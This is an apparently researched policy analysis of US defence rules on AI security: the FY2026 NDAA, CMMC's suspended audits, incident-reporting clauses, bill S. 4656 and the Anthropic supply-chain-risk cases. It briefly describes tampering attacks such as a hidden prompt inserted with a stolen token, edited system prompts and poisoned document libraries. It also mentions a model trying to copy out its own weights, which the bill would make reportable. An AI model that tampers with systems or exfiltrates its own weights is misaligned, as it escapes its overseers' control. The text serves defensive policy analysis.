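Gumbley and Ryan warn of approval fatigue, in which programmers accept a coding assistant's output without really checking it. An officer who has to approve hundreds of routine drafts could easily do the same. It may be better to let small, reversible requests through automatically and have the officer review only large loads, unusual destinations and anything that takes supplies away from a unit in combat.

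## Defence laws, contract rules and incident reporting

A brigade can limit what its logistics assistant may do, but it can't control how the model developer guards the weights or how the integrator approves changes to prompts. The Department of Defense can impose duties on both companies through its contracts. Congress told it to do so in December 2025, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy. A year later, the department doesn't appear to have published the new contract rules, and it has suspended part of the certification scheme that Congress wanted to base them on.

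### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, model extraction, prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, supply chain attacks and attacks through serialisation, such as programs hidden in model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Secretly editing the logistics assistant's prompt would be unauthorised manipulation on any ordinary reading, although the section doesn't name system prompts.

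The department also had to review how well its current practices work and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover models from foreign countries of concern and AI software that staff use without authorisation.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to contractors and requires a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the department acquires. Its definition of that AI expressly includes model weights and "all associated components" of a system's development and deployment. Those components would normally include the system prompt and the chat template, though the text mentions neither.

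The framework has to deal with insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. Security must be proportional to the national security risk of someone stealing the technology or tampering with it. Contractors would have to protect the most capable systems to a level similar to national security systems, which are government systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. The department should draw on NIST's 800 series of security publications where feasible. The draft SL5 Standard is an overlay on one of these publications, so the department could borrow from it.

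None of this binds a contractor until the department amends its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or takes similar action. The duties would then apply to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host the technology. Read literally, that wording excludes a subcontractor that deals only with the integrator. Procurement clauses often require contractors to pass their duties down to subcontractors, and this one would need to do the same to cover them.

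Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises three other relevant sections:

- Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer (the investment firm behind it), or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can grant waivers, for example for research or counterintelligence.
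- Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models and write a department-wide framework for developing and buying them.
- Section 6601 directs the head of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states.

A model's country of origin doesn't reliably show whether somebody has altered it. Section 1532 bars DeepSeek models even if nobody has altered them, but it does not bar an American model that an anonymous volunteer has compressed and poisoned.

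### What the department has delivered

The status report on section 1513 was due on 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won't stop bullets* noted only that the date had passed, and no published account appears to confirm that Congress received the report or that the framework is finished. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

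The policy under section 1512 was due on the same day in June. In August another commentary, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the section's report as still to come. It is unclear whether the department has since completed the policy or the report. It is also unclear whether the NSA guidance is complete, and the Congressional Research Service gives no date for it. The assessment framework under section 1533 isn't due until June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

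The department may have acted without any public record of it, because the reports go to congressional committees and neither section requires the department to publish its policy or framework. But companies have to see contract rules to follow them, so if the department had put the section 1513 requirements into its contracts, law firms would be writing about them.

### The 2025 tailoring guide

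In the meantime, system owners can use the AI cybersecurity tailoring guide that DoD issued in July 2025, five months before the act. The guide adapts the department's usual process for approving computer systems.

The platform that hosts the logistics assistant's model would go through the full process. The model would get a separate security assessment, including integrity checks, code review, supply chain checks and a bill of materials. The team would add the results to the platform's approval file, and an authorising official would then decide whether the assistant may run. If the team finds a serious flaw that it can't fix before deployment, the official can refuse approval or record why the assistant should run anyway.

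Approval is compulsory, but each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, and the people responsible for a system choose which of the listed measures are appropriate and feasible. They must document any departure from the standard measures and track the remaining risks. The guide doesn't apply to systems already in use, but organisations should consider it in their annual reviews.

Two brigades could therefore follow the guide and end up with different protection. One might check only the model file and miss an edited prompt, while the other might also check the prompt and the template.

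The guide also calls for DoD organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, in line with older instructions. The department depends on its contracts to enforce this.

### CMMC and its suspended audits

The main contractor scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which contractors use to show that they protect controlled unclassified information. Congress began it with the defence act for fiscal 2020, but the first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, took effect only in November 2025. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessors.

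The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small and medium-sized suppliers had complained for months about costs and long waits for audits, and that some were reconsidering defence work. A memo of 3 September instructed contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. In late October the department's CMMC task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

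Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information still have to implement 110 security controls from a NIST publication, assess themselves, post their scores and affirm their compliance every year, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

CMMC protects information, not models as such. It could cover the assistant's fine-tuned weights if the department classes them as controlled information because their training data includes requisitions. It probably would not cover the base weights on the developer's commercial servers. Section 1513 is meant to close this gap by extending existing schemes, including CMMC, to AI. But if the department extended CMMC under the current rules, companies would assess their own protection of military models. The department could still require outside audits for the most capable systems, and it would have good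 reason to, because the act requires stronger protection for those systems.

### The 72-hour rule

A procurement clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. Holland & Knight stress that the suspension of CMMC's second phase did not affect this duty.

The clause applies broadly to sensitive unclassified information that a contractor handles for the department and to the systems that hold it. A cyber incident is an action through a computer network that compromises, or could harm, such a system or its information, which includes unauthorised changes as well as leaks. If an intruder edited the assistant's prompt on a server that also held the brigade's requisitions, the integrator would probably have to report it, even though the clause doesn't mention prompts.

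The case is harder if an employee makes the same edit with a valid login, as somebody may have done at xAI, because the company might treat it as a personnel matter. The clause probably also doesn't cover the theft of base weights from a commercial system that holds no defence information. The brigade might then never learn that an adversary had a copy of the model its assistant is built on.

### The definition in S. 4656

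The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S. 4656 that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, would cover both kinds of attack by name. It would add a reporting clause to the contracts of companies that supply frontier models to the department. They would have to report the theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours of discovering it. The same rule would apply to credible evidence of an attempt and to a model trying to copy out its own weights.

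The same time limit applies to the "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts, training data, stored versions of a model, safety filters and update mechanisms. It also applies to retrieval corpora, the document libraries used by systems such as the logistics assistant. The bill doesn't mention chat templates or tool descriptions, but a broader category for supply chain compromises would probably cover them.

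The table compares the two rules for a contractor subject to both. The middle column is inferred from the general terms of the existing clause.

| Event | Existing 72-hour clause | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies fine-tuned weights from a server with military records | Probably reportable | Reportable within 72 hours |
| A thief copies base weights from a purely commercial system | Probably not | Reportable within 72 hours |
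| An intruder edits the system prompt on a server with military records | Probably reportable | Reportable within 72 hours |
| Somebody plants instructions in the document library | Depends on how they got in | Probably reportable within 72 hours |
| The contractor finds a backdoor that nobody appears to have used | Probably not | Reportable within seven days |

Each report would have to state, as far as the company knows, whether anyone had accessed, altered or taken weights, prompts, training data or source code. The department would pass it to the contracting officer, the NSA's AI security centre, Cyber Command and several other offices, and notify Congress within seven days. This would help with shared components, because one office could warn every programme that uses the same model.

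The bill's main weakness is its limited reach. It covers companies that develop or provide a frontier model, meaning one the secretary has designated as important to national security. An integrator that built the assistant on a small open-weight model could fall outside it. A consultancy in the position of Accenture, whose contractor reportedly connected a coding agent to a Pentagon network, probably would too. Companies would also be unable to report thefts they hadn't detected.

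The bill would also require fallback procedures and adequate logs before the department could use AI in high-consequence applications. Support for lethal targeting would automatically count as high-consequence. Logistics would count only if the secretary decided that a failure could, for example, cause major mission failure.

Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Separately, the House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The House bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate version would standardise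 how systems are approved across the services. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, apparently from mid-November, still cites the fiscal 2027 defence act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that the act had not yet become law.

### "Supply chain risk" and the Anthropic dispute

In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and accept all lawful uses. This was the Pentagon's best-known use of supply chain law that year, though it didn't involve theft or tampering. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the appeals court that the two laws are different legal authorities, and this difference largely explains why two courts reached opposite results.

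| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

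Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that enforcing a contract's restrictions in good faith did not make Anthropic a saboteur or an adversary. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record for its actions as "slim". Lin also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

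The appeals court in Washington sided with the government under the broader law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the legal sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's motives didn't matter because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function. The court had earlier refused to suspend the designation, weighing the military's need for AI during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

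Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. In October, seventeen former national security officials argued that Hegseth announced the decision first and found reasons for it afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

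Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

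Technical tampering means changing a component without its owner's approval. The Amazon Q attacker did this by using a stolen token to put a hidden prompt into another company's product. Anthropic, by contrast, built its restrictions into its own product and told the customer about them. If the department installed that model unchanged, every hash and signature would match.

The government's concern has some technical basis, because a developer that trains a model and supplies its updates can change how the model behaves. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court still relied on the company's control of training and its theoretical ability to push updates. But every developer, including OpenAI and Google, controls its own training, so this is a reason to inspect all their updates, not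 evidence that any of them has tampered with a model.

A security officer therefore can't tell from the phrase "supply chain risk" whether a model is compromised, but the designation does affect what a contractor may use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as binding and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude. That search would be difficult for an integrator without a list of its components.

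### Cost, duplication and voluntary practice

Companies' main objection to security rules is the cost, especially for small suppliers. The Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC costs a small company $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself, according to MeriTalk. Suspending the outside assessments would therefore save only about a third, presumably because companies would still have to put the controls in place.

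The extra $205,200 is worth spending if

d × H > $205,200,

where d is the reduction in the chance of a breach and H is the harm the breach would do. If the harm is $1 million, the assessment has to cut the chance of a breach by at least 21 percentage points, which seems unlikely. If it is $100 million, a cut of about 0.2 points is enough. These values of H are invented, but they show why the same audit could be wasteful for a machine shop and cheap for a company that holds the weights of a targeting model. Section 1513 already requires this kind of weighing, including the cost of slowing down AI development.

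The other complaint is that rules are duplicated. S. 4656 would add to the duplication because it leaves all other reporting duties in place. An integrator whose fine-tuned weights were stolen could have to report the same theft twice, both times within 72 hours. The department could accept one form for both reports. It already reduces duplication in a similar way for cloud services. A service with the civilian government's security approval automatically qualifies for the Pentagon's tier for public information, and needs only additional controls to handle more sensitive data.

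Supporters of binding rules reply that companies tend to overlook threats such as model theft and poisoned training data when nobody requires them to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that procurement requirements give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start. The group lobbied for the provision, so it isn't neutral, but some AI laboratories' weak security plans in early 2025 lend its argument some support.

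Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that "Compliance doesn't equal security", which is a fair point against relying on audits, since an audit shows a company's condition on only one day. However, Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department halted the scheme partly because companies were struggling to meet standards that already applied to them. If so, self-assessment is a weak substitute for audits, because a company that is behind on its controls has a reason to overstate its compliance.

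The British government's voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, is more specific about prompts than the American act. Under the code, developers should log changes to system prompts and release hashes of model components so that users can verify them. The code is for AI developers in general, not just defence suppliers. An integrator that followed it would have a record of who changed the assistant's paragraph on ranking transport requests, and when. The brigade could rely on that record only if its contract required the integrator to keep it.
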